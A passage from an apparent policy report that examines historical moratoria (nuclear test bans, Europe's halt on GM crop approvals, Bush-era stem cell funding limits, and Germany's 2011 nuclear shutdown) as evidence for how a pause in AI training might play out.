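Officials continued to negotiate after the public had lost interest. In the mid-1960s the United States was planning a nuclear force for NATO, and the Soviet Union feared that this would bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. According to McDonnell, the two governments agreed between 1964 and 1966 to keep NATO's existing arrangements and deny West Germany nuclear weapons of its own. This opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. By 1975, 99 states had signed, though Boyer notes that those most likely to build a bomb had not.

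In 1972 the superpowers also limited their missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers for five years. A 1974 treaty limited the size of underground tests. In 1978 President Carter's Secretary of State still called a complete test ban "a central element" of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, in a letter published by the National Security Archive.

The catch-up was real, but the 1963 treaty deserves only part of the credit. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. The superpowers also gave up little under the agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted other countries, and the 1972 freeze limited only launchers while the Americans were fitting missiles with several warheads each. A researcher based in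 Sweden complained in the 1970s that neither side had scrapped a weapon except to replace it with a better one.

Wittner links peaks of protest to vigorous government action on disarmament, according to the Wilson Center. The agreements of 1968 and 1972 don't fit this pattern, since protesters were then busy with Vietnam, but his argument may explain why those agreements required so little of the superpowers. Public concern returned in the late 1970s, and in June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. Five years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles, though this also depended on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to disarm.

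Governments finished negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. They had carried out more than 1,400 tests in the meantime. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025, explains that the treaty is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, the association lists North Korea as the only country to have tested since 1998, most recently in 2017.

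## Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops or foods between 1998 and 2004, although no law or treaty barred approvals. Some governments blocked new products by refusing to vote for them until the EU had stricter rules. The rules were ready in 2003, yet European farmers can still plant only one GM crop, a type of maize the EU approved in 1998.

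### How governments stopped approvals

A GM crop carries genes that biologists have added in a laboratory, such as a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to insect pests. Under an EU directive of 1990, a company that wanted to run a field trial applied to the country concerned. To sell a crop, it needed EU-wide permission, for which it applied to one national authority. That authority assessed the risks and, if it was in favour, sent its opinion to the other member states and to the European Commission, the EU's executive. If any government objected, national officials voted on the product, and if they couldn't agree, ministers voted. Approval needed a qualified majority, in which larger countries had more votes. If ministers also failed to decide, the Commission was supposed to approve the product itself.

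The EU had approved 18 GM organisms by 1998, according to a Commission memo in Times Higher Education's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004). Public protests then led large food retailers to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products, as Murphy and Levidow describe in *Introduction*. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The five countries held 30 of the 87 votes among ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision.

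Several other governments, including those of Austria, Germany and Sweden, announced that they would authorise no genetically modified product until it had been shown to do no harm. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reported that Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, described the result as a de facto moratorium, though "legally-speaking we cannot call it that". The Commission replied that it had a legal duty to keep processing applications, according to BioWorld, but for five years it did not use its power to approve products without the ministers.

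The halt applied only to new products. Companies could still run field trials, and farmers could still plant the crops the EU had already approved.

### What Europeans told the Eurobarometer

The European Commission has measured attitudes to biotechnology since 1991 through its Eurobarometer surveys. One question asked whether biotechnology or genetic engineering would improve people's way of life over the next 20 years, have no effect or make things worse. The Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) turned the answers into an index by subtracting the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists and dividing the result by the percentage who gave any opinion. In 2010, 53 per cent expected an improvement, 20 per cent harm and 7 per cent no effect, which gives an index of 41 on a scale from −100 to 100.

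Respondents also said whether they agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The table shows the percentage who agreed among those with an opinion. The averages give every country equal weight.

| | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 countries in the EU in 1999 | 50 | 39 | 42 | 32 | 28 |
| The five that declared a suspension | 44 | 31 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| The other ten | 52 | 44 | 48 | 35 | 31 |
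| Denmark (declared a suspension) | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| Greece (declared a suspension) | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |

Support for GM food fell by 11 points between 1996 and 1999, recovered slightly during the halt, and had dropped again by 2005, the year after approvals resumed. In Britain, the index of optimism about biotechnology in general fell from 53 in 1991 to 5 in 1999 but recovered to 50 by 2005. Most Europeans also favoured medical uses throughout, so their hostility to GM food did not spread to the rest of biotechnology.

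### Did the halt calm people or frighten them?

The evidence is mixed on whether the halt calmed the public by showing that governments were in control. Support recovered slightly between 1999 and 2002, and *Climate change for biotechnology?* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2003) found less opposition to GM crops and food in Britain after 1999. But average support did not recover at all in the five countries that had declared a suspension, where people had the most reason to feel that their governments had listened. Any calming effect was also brief, since support in 2010 was far below its level at the start of the halt.

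*The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) argues that Europeans eventually became less worried about GM food. The share who said they worried about GM ingredients in food fell from 63 per cent in 2005 to 27 per cent in 2019. However, the two surveys used different lists of risks, and the rank of GM ingredients among them barely changed, from seventh of 14 to eighth of 15. Much of the apparent fall may come from how the surveys measured worry.

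The opposite claim is that official caution confirmed people's fears, because people assumed governments would not block a safe product. In 2002 opposition to GM crops was strongest in countries whose governments supported the moratorium, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. In 2010 the European Commission's researchers also found that support for GM food was generally low in countries that banned GM crops and higher in those that grew them. They thought this might show a link between public policy and private attitudes, but governments may simply have followed their voters.

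The earlier surveys favour that explanation. The five countries that later declared a suspension were already less supportive in 1996. From 1996 to 2010, support fell almost as much in the other ten countries (21 points) as in those five (24 points). Danish opinion hardly moved, although Denmark helped to lead the halt. Austrians were the least supportive in 1996, and their support was about the same in 2010. Support fell by about half in the Netherlands and in Spain, which grows most of Europe's GM maize.

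A national government's caution therefore explains little of the change in its own country. The halt may still have had an effect across the whole EU, but the surveys can't show this because it applied in every member state, leaving none for comparison. It is also unclear whether the first big fall came before or after the halt began, because the Eurobarometer did not ask this question between 1996 and 1999. Other events in those years could also explain the fall. Lucht (2015), in *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, points to a series of food scares, including BSE ("mad cow disease") and dioxin contamination, that damaged general trust in food safety.

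Both claims are wrong in their strong forms. The halt did not persuade the public to accept GM food, and support for it collapsed even where governments had not campaigned against it.

### The rules governments wrote

Governments used the time to write rules. At the meeting where the five governments announced their suspension, ministers also reached a political agreement on replacing the 1990 directive. According to edie's *EU*, approvals would last at most ten years, companies would have to make each product traceable, and authorities could consider ethics as well as science. The EU adopted the new directive in 2001, and it took effect in October 2002.

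Two more laws followed in 2003. One put the new European Food Safety Authority in charge of assessing GM food and animal feed for the whole EU, and required labels even on products, such as refined oil, in which no test could detect the modification. The other required each business in the supply chain to tell the next which GM organisms a product contained.

The condition for ending the halt changed as these laws progressed. In December 2000 the EU agreed the text of the new directive, but the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that governments wanted further proposals before they considered resuming approvals, according to a news report on the campaign site GMWatch, *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*. When the directive took effect, ministers still refused to reconsider the halt because they had not agreed on labelling and tracing, according to a Friends of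 the Earth statement on the same site, *EU member states refuse to reconsider the moratorium* (2002).

The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn called Bt-11 for use as food. According to Scott, in *Euro GM moratorium ends*, national officials and then ministers had failed to agree on whether it was safe. The Commission then approved it using a power it had held throughout the halt. The new laws had given governments what they asked for in 1999, but too few of them were willing to vote for a product.

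### Why farmers have only one crop

Governments continued to disagree after 2004, so the Commission alone had to decide on each product. It approved imports much more readily than planting. Ichim counts 202 EU approvals by 2018, including 99 for food, 100 for feed and only three for cultivation. European farmers could therefore feed their animals imported GM crops that they could not grow themselves. Lucht found almost no labelled GM food in most EU countries, so shoppers noticed little difference.

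Some governments also banned crops that the EU had approved, using a safeguard clause meant for newly discovered risks. These bans became part of a World Trade Organization (WTO) case that the United States and Canada began against the EU in May 2003 and that Argentina joined. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the United States argued that the halt was also encouraging some developing countries to restrict GM imports and research.

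A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had existed and had caused undue delay. *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, by the Global Farmer Network, which supports GM crops, reports that the panel found such delays for 24 of 27 products. The panel also found that nine bans by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg were not based on proper risk assessments. But the legal summary *From 800 pages to 1* (2006) explains that the panel did not consider whether GM products were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

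The ruling changed little. According to Lieberman and Zito's *Contested frames*, the panel imposed no sanctions and only told the EU to follow its own procedures in future. By then the EU had resumed approvals. The complaint had come from exporters and their governments, and European shoppers showed no sign of wanting the products back.

A 2015 EU directive gave opponents of GM crops a firmer legal basis for national bans by letting each government restrict cultivation on its own territory for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. This could have made governments more willing to approve crops for other countries to grow. Eleven of the 28 member states chose to keep cultivation legal, but Ichim found that planting did not spread. In 2018 only Spain and Portugal grew GM maize, on 120,990 hectares. Farmers in Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had voluntarily stopped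 growing it.

The law was therefore only part of the obstacle. The one available crop is a maize that resists particular insects, so it is worth buying only where those insects are a serious problem and the farmer can sell the harvest.

### A winter in one region

The fall in applications for field trials shows how quickly companies lost interest. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, counted 1,687 applications between 1991 and 2001. The annual number fell by 76 per cent from 1998 to 2001, to just 61. They attribute this mainly to the moratorium, and the timing supports them. Figures from Germany's Robert Koch Institute, reproduced by GMWatch (2002), show 248 applications in 1999, when ministers declared the halt, then 145 in 2000, 70 in 2001 and 49 in 2002.

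In the same period, American companies and researchers notified their government of 900 to 1,100 trials a year, according to a *Nature Biotechnology* article that GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*. These counts exaggerate the gap with Europe, because an American trial needed a new notification every year, while a European one lasted 2.6 years on average. But even after allowing for this difference, Lheureux and Menrad found no comparable decline in the United States.

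In 2002, researchers working for the European Commission surveyed companies, universities and public laboratories. In the previous four years, 39 per cent of all respondents and 61 per cent of those in the private sector had cancelled GM research projects, according to a Commission statement in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003). The main reasons were unclear law, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. Small companies had stopped innovative work on GM plants, while large ones had moved research and trials abroad. The survey counted projects rather than jobs, so it is less clear how many people lost work.

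A shortage of money across European biotechnology at the time may have made the cuts worse. In 2003 the EU's enterprise commissioner, Erkki Liikanen, blamed a collapse in investor confidence for difficulties in practically the whole industry, Just Food reported. But the shortage doesn't explain why companies moved GM plant research to other countries instead of just reducing it.

European trials partly recovered after the halt. Researchers submitted more than 100 applications in 2009, according to WATTAgNet's *EU researching fewer new genetically modified plants* (2012). But numbers fell again, to about ten a year between 2014 and 2018. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved its plant research division to the United States. Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline* presents the move as a response to public opposition. Protesters had also destroyed trial crops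 for years. The rules were settled during this second decline, so clear law was not enough to revive research while companies doubted they could sell the results.

Italy's experience was more extreme. *The history of GM crops in Italy* describes about 300 field trials between 1992 and 2004, followed by two decades with no new ones. A 2005 law required anyone planting a GM crop to follow an official protocol for that species, but set no deadline for writing the protocols. Nineteen years later, the agriculture ministry had not approved any. This was the kind of lock-in Barnett feared for AI, except that it came from the government's failure to produce the protocols its own law required.

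Farmers worldwide planted 58.7 million hectares of GM crops in 2002 and 191.7 million in 2018, when the EU had 0.06 per cent of the total. The halt therefore caused a winter in Europe but not worldwide, because companies could develop and sell the same crops in the Americas and Asia.

This is good evidence that a restriction can drive away investment even when it doesn't forbid research. European companies could still test plants, but they stopped when they no longer expected to sell them. During a pause in training, AI companies would still earn money from existing models, while plant biotechnology companies in Europe never had existing products to rely on. But AI companies would face the same doubt about whether governments would ever let them sell the next product. The European experience suggests that investment would move elsewhere if the pause covered only one region.

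### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR reopened the question because they can make a small change at a chosen place in a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way had to go through the same approval process as other GM crops. Researchers could still test them. *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), by Testbiotech, a group critical of genetic engineering, counts about 100 trials in Europe since 2016, including those in Britain.

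After more than eight years of negotiation, the EU relaxed its rules. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) identifies the new law as Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026. The regulation divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules.

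At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. These traits made GM crops successful elsewhere. The rules will apply from 2028, two years after the regulation enters into force.

The public had already made a similar distinction. In the 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 55 per cent of Europeans supported apples given a disease-resistance gene from wild apples, but only 33 per cent supported apples given one from another species. Interviewers described both as ways to reduce pesticide use. Lawmakers therefore had some reason to think that people would accept gene-edited plants more readily than older genetically modified ones.

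ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reported that a coalition of 30 farming and food organisations had welcomed the law. Critics in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) complained that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The EU has created no similar route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. Crops with genes from unrelated species, the subject of the original halt, remain under the strict rules that followed it.

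## American limits on stem cell funding, 2001 to 2009

American patients and their families campaigned for embryonic stem cell research after President George W. Bush limited federal funding for it in August 2001, whereas European shoppers never campaigned to get GM food back. The patients and families persuaded Californians to borrow $3 billion for the research, and Congress voted twice to relax the limits.

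### What Bush allowed

Most cells do a single job, but an embryonic stem cell can renew itself and turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Doctors hoped to use such cells to replace damaged tissue. Removing the cells destroys the embryo, which is in its first week of development and is usually left over from fertility treatment. The cells then keep dividing in the laboratory as a "line" that many researchers can share.

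James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from the company Geron because Congress had banned federal funding for research that created or destroyed human embryos. The Clinton administration's lawyers then decided that the cells were not embryos, so the government could pay for research on cell lines that someone else had made. The NIH invited applications in 2000, but the Bush administration put them on hold, as Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) recount in *Growing Stem Cells*.

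On 9 August 2001, Bush announced that scientists could spend federal money on research using stem cell lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made", in his words (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2001). They could not spend it on making new lines or studying any made later. Bush counted more than 60 existing lines, but most had been grown on mouse cells, and the contamination made them less useful for treating patients.

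Bush did not restrict private or state funding. Scientists could study newer stem cell lines if they found other money and kept the work physically separate from anything the federal government had paid for. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his work in the field because these arrangements took so much time.

The White House later pointed out that no federal money had gone to this research before Bush, so in one sense he had relaxed a ban. Scientists saw a restriction because they had expected the more generous Clinton rules to take effect. Most Americans approved of the decision at first, by 60 per cent to 34 per cent in a poll taken over the next three days, according to Gallup's *Stem Cell Research*.

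### From patient groups to Proposition 71

Some patient advocates objected. That night Daniel Perry, who ran the Alliance for Aging Research, issued a statement entitled *President Bush Fails Leadership Test on Stem Cell Research* (Perry, 2001). Two days after the decision, Bush encouraged patients to hope, saying in *The President's Radio Address* (Bush, 2001) that the cells could help people with juvenile diabetes, Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and spinal cord injuries. Famous people joined the campaign, including the actors Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed, and Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's, and Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's.

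The campaign had its greatest success in California. In 2002 the state legislature declared the research legal but gave it no money, and a tax increase would have needed a supermajority. Robert Klein, a wealthy property developer whose son had juvenile diabetes, therefore took the question to the voters. He brought together scientists, rich donors and disease advocacy groups, and both his admirers and his critics credited him with the result (Adelson and Weinberg 2010, *The California Stem Cell Initiative*).

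His measure, Proposition 71, created a state institute to pay for stem cell research and let it borrow $3 billion, with a limit of $350 million a year. Interest would roughly double the cost. The NIH spent less than $25 million on embryonic stem cells in 2003, according to Scientific American's *California Bets Big on Stem Cell Research*. The leaders of the American Diabetes Association, the Parkinson's Action Network and a cancer research coalition signed the official argument in favour. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call for a pause in recombinant DNA research, signed a reply to the opponents.

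The state Republican Party opposed the measure because of its cost, and the Catholic Church and anti-abortion groups opposed it on moral grounds. But the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, and some conservative donors supported it. Thomas Coleman, a home builder whose daughter developed diabetes at five, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the vote "usurps the federal government's ability to stop embryonic stem cell research".

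The measure's supporters spent $34.7 million, according to the same newspaper, as quoted in California Stem Cell Report (2005). California Healthline reported that about two months before the vote, supporters had raised $10.7 million and opponents $75,000. The measure passed in November 2004 by 59.1 per cent to 40.9.

Lawsuits then delayed the bond sale for three years, but other states had also begun to fund the research. New Jersey awarded the first state research grants in December 2005, and Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Wisconsin approved their own programmes. A few states restricted the research instead. Louisiana, for example, banned any destruction of embryos and gave them the legal status of persons.

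In 2006 Congress passed a bill to expand federal funding, and Bush vetoed it. He vetoed a similar bill in 2007, although in a Gallup poll that April only 31 per cent of Americans said he should. Supporters never had the two-thirds majority they needed to override his vetoes. In March 2009 President Obama ended Bush's limits by executive order. Congress's older ban remained, so federal money could pay for research on new stem cell lines but not for making them.

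The federal limits that had prompted California to create its institute ended in 2009, but the institute continued. When its money ran low, voters approved another $5.5 billion in 2020, but with only 51.09 per cent in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*.

### What moved public opinion

Gallup asked every May whether "medical research using stem cells obtained from human embryos" was morally acceptable or morally wrong. The Pew Research Center asked whether it was more important to conduct stem cell research that might lead to new cures or to avoid destroying the potential life of human embryos. Gallup also asked, less often, what the government should do about its funding restrictions. The table shows percentages of all respondents.

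| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable (Gallup) | 52 | 54 | 54 | 60 | 61 | 64 | 62 | 57 |
| Morally wrong (Gallup) | 39 | 38 | 37 | 33 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Research matters more (Pew) | 43 | – | 52 in August, 56 in December | 57 | – | 51 | – | – |
| Ease or end the restrictions (Gallup) | – | – | 55 | 53 | – | 60 | – | 52 |

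Support rose by 12 to 14 points from 2002 to its peak and then slipped. The level of support depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2010, 59 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the research was acceptable. In USCCB's *Stem Cell Research Study 2010* (2010), a poll published by the Catholic bishops, 38 per cent were in favour and 47 per cent were opposed when asked about using "your federal tax dollars" for experiments in which "live embryos would be destroyed".

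The limits alone do not explain the rise, because they did not change. People also did not turn against them immediately. Just before Bush's announcement, 55 per cent of Americans told Gallup they supported federal funding. Pew Research Center's *Introduction and Summary* gives a figure of 43 per cent for 2002, though its question may have differed from Gallup's. Gallup's measure of moral acceptance then barely moved until May 2004, but rose six points by May 2005. Those twelve months included the Proposition 71 campaign and a presidential election in which the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, promised to expand funding.

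The election also turned stem cells into a party issue. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* (Nisbet and Markowitz, 2014) reviews studies showing that party had no significant effect on people's views from 2001 to 2003, after accounting for religion and other factors. Republican leaders were divided at that time, and Democratic strategists then used the issue to attract moderate Republicans. Among 425 registered voters interviewed twice in the autumn of 2004, the share who knew that Kerry favoured federal funding rose from 43 to 68 per cent within about a month. After the election, party did predict people's views. By 2007, 60 per cent of Democrats but only 37 per cent of Republicans put the research first, according to Pew Research Center's *Declining Majority of Americans Favor Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2008).

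Party loyalty explains this gap better than it explains the overall rise, since it should have pushed Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions. The rise probably came more from people hearing about possible cures. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about the issue grew from 27 per cent in March 2002 to 47 per cent in December 2004. News reports emphasised breakthroughs and quoted far more supporters of the research than opponents. In 2007, 62 per cent of people who had heard a lot supported the research, compared with 33 per cent of those who had heard nothing, though better-informed people may have been more favourable to begin with. Campaigning therefore seems to have changed opinion, and Bush's limits gave campaigners something to oppose.

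### What happened to the research

Furman and colleagues estimated how much research the United States lost. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the decision and counted how many later papers by American and by foreign authors cited them. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered this method in 1998, but Bush's policy did not affect it. If American research fell further behind foreign research in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

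By this measure, American output was 35 to 40 per cent lower than expected after 2001. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, shrank to 29 per cent over the next four years and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007. The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions did not. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

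The shortfall was already 51 per cent in 2001, although Bush did not announce his policy until August and papers usually take months to appear. Furman and colleagues therefore think that uncertainty after the 2000 election, as well as the policy itself, may have discouraged researchers.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on total American output. In their sample of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, published from 1999 to 2010, Americans accounted for 34 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of papers on other stem cells over the same years and 34 per cent of papers on RNA interference. The two studies are largely compatible. Both found an early lag and a later recovery, and the lag hardly affects the total for the whole period because scientists published only 42 of the 1,847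 papers in the first five years.

The limits did reduce the work they were aimed at. Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate by Moon and Cho that American research on making new lines fell by about 6 per cent relative to other American work on embryonic stem cells. But that research made up less than a tenth of the field.

The research also moved, with publications after about 2007 rising sharply in the states that had started funding it early and falling in those that never did. California alone produced 30 per cent of American papers. American scientists also worked with colleagues in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, against 1.5 times in the other two fields. Neither study followed individual scientists, so it is unclear how many changed jobs and how many only found new funders or partners.

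Legal bans seem to have had a much larger effect than Bush's limits on funding. Ten countries with restrictive rules, many of which made the research illegal, produced 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells but about a quarter of papers in the other two fields. An AI pause that prohibited training would be closer to these bans than to the funding limits, so the American recovery is weak evidence that AI research would continue during such a pause.

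### Why patients fought for the research

The campaign relied on people who expected a cure for a disease they could name. In September 2005 the Genetics and Public Policy Center surveyed 2,212 Americans. Baptist Press reported that 67 per cent agreed it "would be terrible" if policies that hindered the research delayed cures, and 53 per cent said the same about policies that led to the destruction of embryos.

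Patients in the stem cell campaign fought for treatments that did not yet exist. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of an AI pause, that most of the people a better model would have helped would never know it. AI companies could win similar support by naming the diseases they expect their next model to help cure. However, medical researchers could keep using existing AI models during a pause in training, whereas Bush withheld money for research on newer cell lines that patients thought essential.

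Many voters also did not share the moral belief behind the limits. In August 2001, 36 per cent of Americans told Gallup that embryos deserved the same protection as other human lives, while 60 per cent preferred the statement that an embryo cannot develop on its own. For the second group, the limits had drawbacks and no benefit. An AI pause is more like the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because it is meant to protect everyone, including those who lose by it. People who thought the danger imaginary would still see only the drawbacks, but they would disagree with the pause's supporters about facts rather than morality, so new evidence could change their minds.

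Finally, opponents of the limits did not have to overturn them, because states and donors could legally fund the research instead. States could not get around a national ban on training AI models by providing their own funding, but other countries could take advantage of such a ban. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which people in China, India and Brazil described America's reluctance to pursue stem cell research as an opportunity for their own countries.

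This was a backlash against a restriction, but it did not discredit every other limit on the research. Proposition 71 prohibited the new institute from funding attempts to clone a human being. In 2009 Obama refused to fund research on stem cells from cloned embryos, although scientists had asked him to. But Californians wrote a right to conduct stem cell research into their state constitution, which makes it harder for the state to restrict the research.

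## Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011

In March 2011 the German government shut down the country's oldest nuclear reactors for three months, and none of them ever restarted. Unlike Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, the moratorium had an end date from the start. But before that summer was over, it was replaced by a law that closed every reactor in the country in stages. Most Germans supported the phase-out for about a decade and turned against it in 2022, when only three reactors were left.

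### The position before Fukushima

Germans have campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s, and the campaign grew after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the electricity companies to close all reactors by the early 2020s. According to Agora Energiewende's *What are Germany’s nuclear, coal and fossil gas phase-out strategies?*, the agreement limited how long the plants could run and how much electricity they could produce in total.

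The centre-right coalition that Chancellor Angela Merkel formed in 2009 thought this was too early. In the autumn of 2010 it extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. The reactors then supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Five months after the extension, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan.

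### How three months became permanent

Merkel suspended the extension on 14 March. The next day she met the premiers of the five states with nuclear plants and announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down, at least for the three months, as DW's *Off the grid* (2011) reported. An eighth, already out of service, stayed offline. The eight together could produce 8,336 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Billion-euro nuclear shutdown in Germany* (2011). Merkel promised a safety review of all the country's reactors and said that after 15 June "we will know how to proceed", as quoted in IndustryWeek's *Germany Shuts Down Seven Reactors Temporarily*.

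State elections soon made it hard to switch the reactors back on. *Germany's reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan*, an analysis dated 16 March 2011 from the Polish research institute OSW, called the measures "mainly a PR trick" to calm the public before the elections. If that was the aim, the measures failed. Nuclear safety was a crucial issue in a state election on 20 March, and Merkel then announced an ethics commission on nuclear power, according to The Irish Times' *Merkel in U-turn on nuclear reactor life extensions*. A week later her party lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, and the Greens went on to lead a state government for the first time. Restarting the old reactors would have meant reversing policy a second time in front of the same voters.

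The reviews gave little technical reason to keep the reactors shut. On 16 May the Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the government, found German plants better prepared than Fukushima for flooding and power loss. It found no consistent link between a plant's robustness and its age or design, so its tests did not support singling out the oldest reactors. Two weeks later, the ethics commission concluded that the risks of nuclear power might not have changed but that people now perceived them differently, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*. The commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade because less risky alternatives existed.

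Parliament passed the exit law by a large majority on 30 June. The only politicians who opposed it wanted to close the plants faster, according to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*. Three opposition parties had called for closing the oldest reactors just before Merkel ordered it, according to DW's *U-turn* (2011). No party in parliament was therefore likely to offer voters a reversal at the next election.

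The law ended the licences of the eight idle reactors on 6 August 2011. Three of the other nine closed between 2015 and 2019, three more at the end of 2021, and the last three in April 2023.

Germany could also manage without the eight reactors. *Green governments* (2020), a study of the new administration in Baden-Württemberg, points out that the country is well connected to Europe's electricity market and trades a lot of power with its neighbours. A shortage in the spring of 2011 might have forced Merkel to restart some of the plants. There was no shortage, so she could leave them off with little political damage, whereas somebody would have had to defend a decision to restart them.

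### What the exit cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost of the phase-out in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, using hourly records of how German power plants operated. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and transmission limits. They then compared the closures with a scenario in which the reactors kept running. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables.

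The economists estimated that the exit cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that was the cost of deaths from air pollution, caused by burning more fossil fuel. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated these deaths at 1,100 a year. Wholesale electricity prices also rose. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile.

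Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that the study's question was too narrow. He said everyone already knew that coal was probably more harmful than nuclear power, and that it was more important to ask how much nuclear energy the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. His criticism does not dispute the study's estimate.

A more damaging objection is that the exit made room for wind and solar power. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the closures greatly accelerated investment in renewables, which lowered their price worldwide, and that the exit therefore didn't raise carbon emissions overall. Agora Energiewende (2021) calculated that between 2010 and 2020 renewable output grew by twice as much as nuclear output fell. But the new wind and solar plants could have replaced coal if the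 reactors had stayed open. The earlier version of the study by Jarvis and his colleagues suggested that Germany would then have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity. The disagreement is about how many of the new plants companies would have built without the exit.

Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, compared Germany with a mix of other European countries that had nuclear power, weighted to match Germany's record before the exit. For about six years, German carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose relative to those of the mix. The gap began to narrow in 2017 and had closed by 2023, which they attribute mainly to Germany's faster growth in renewables. On this evidence the relative rise in emissions was temporary, though the earlier emissions and the deaths can't be undone.

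Two other studies found that Germany burned more fossil fuel because of the exit. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions to the exit. In *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, published by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues calculate that the closures removed 800 terawatt-hours of electricity, about two years of national demand, and that fossil fuels replaced almost all of it.

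### When opinion turned

In June 2011, 54 per cent of Germans supported Merkel's response to Fukushima, according to a poll for the public broadcaster ARD cited in Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (2023). Some of those who did not may have wanted a faster exit, because support was higher when surveys asked broader questions. In one survey after the accident, 82 per cent supported leaving nuclear power and expanding renewables. Deschenes reports that 81 per cent still backed the exit in 2015.

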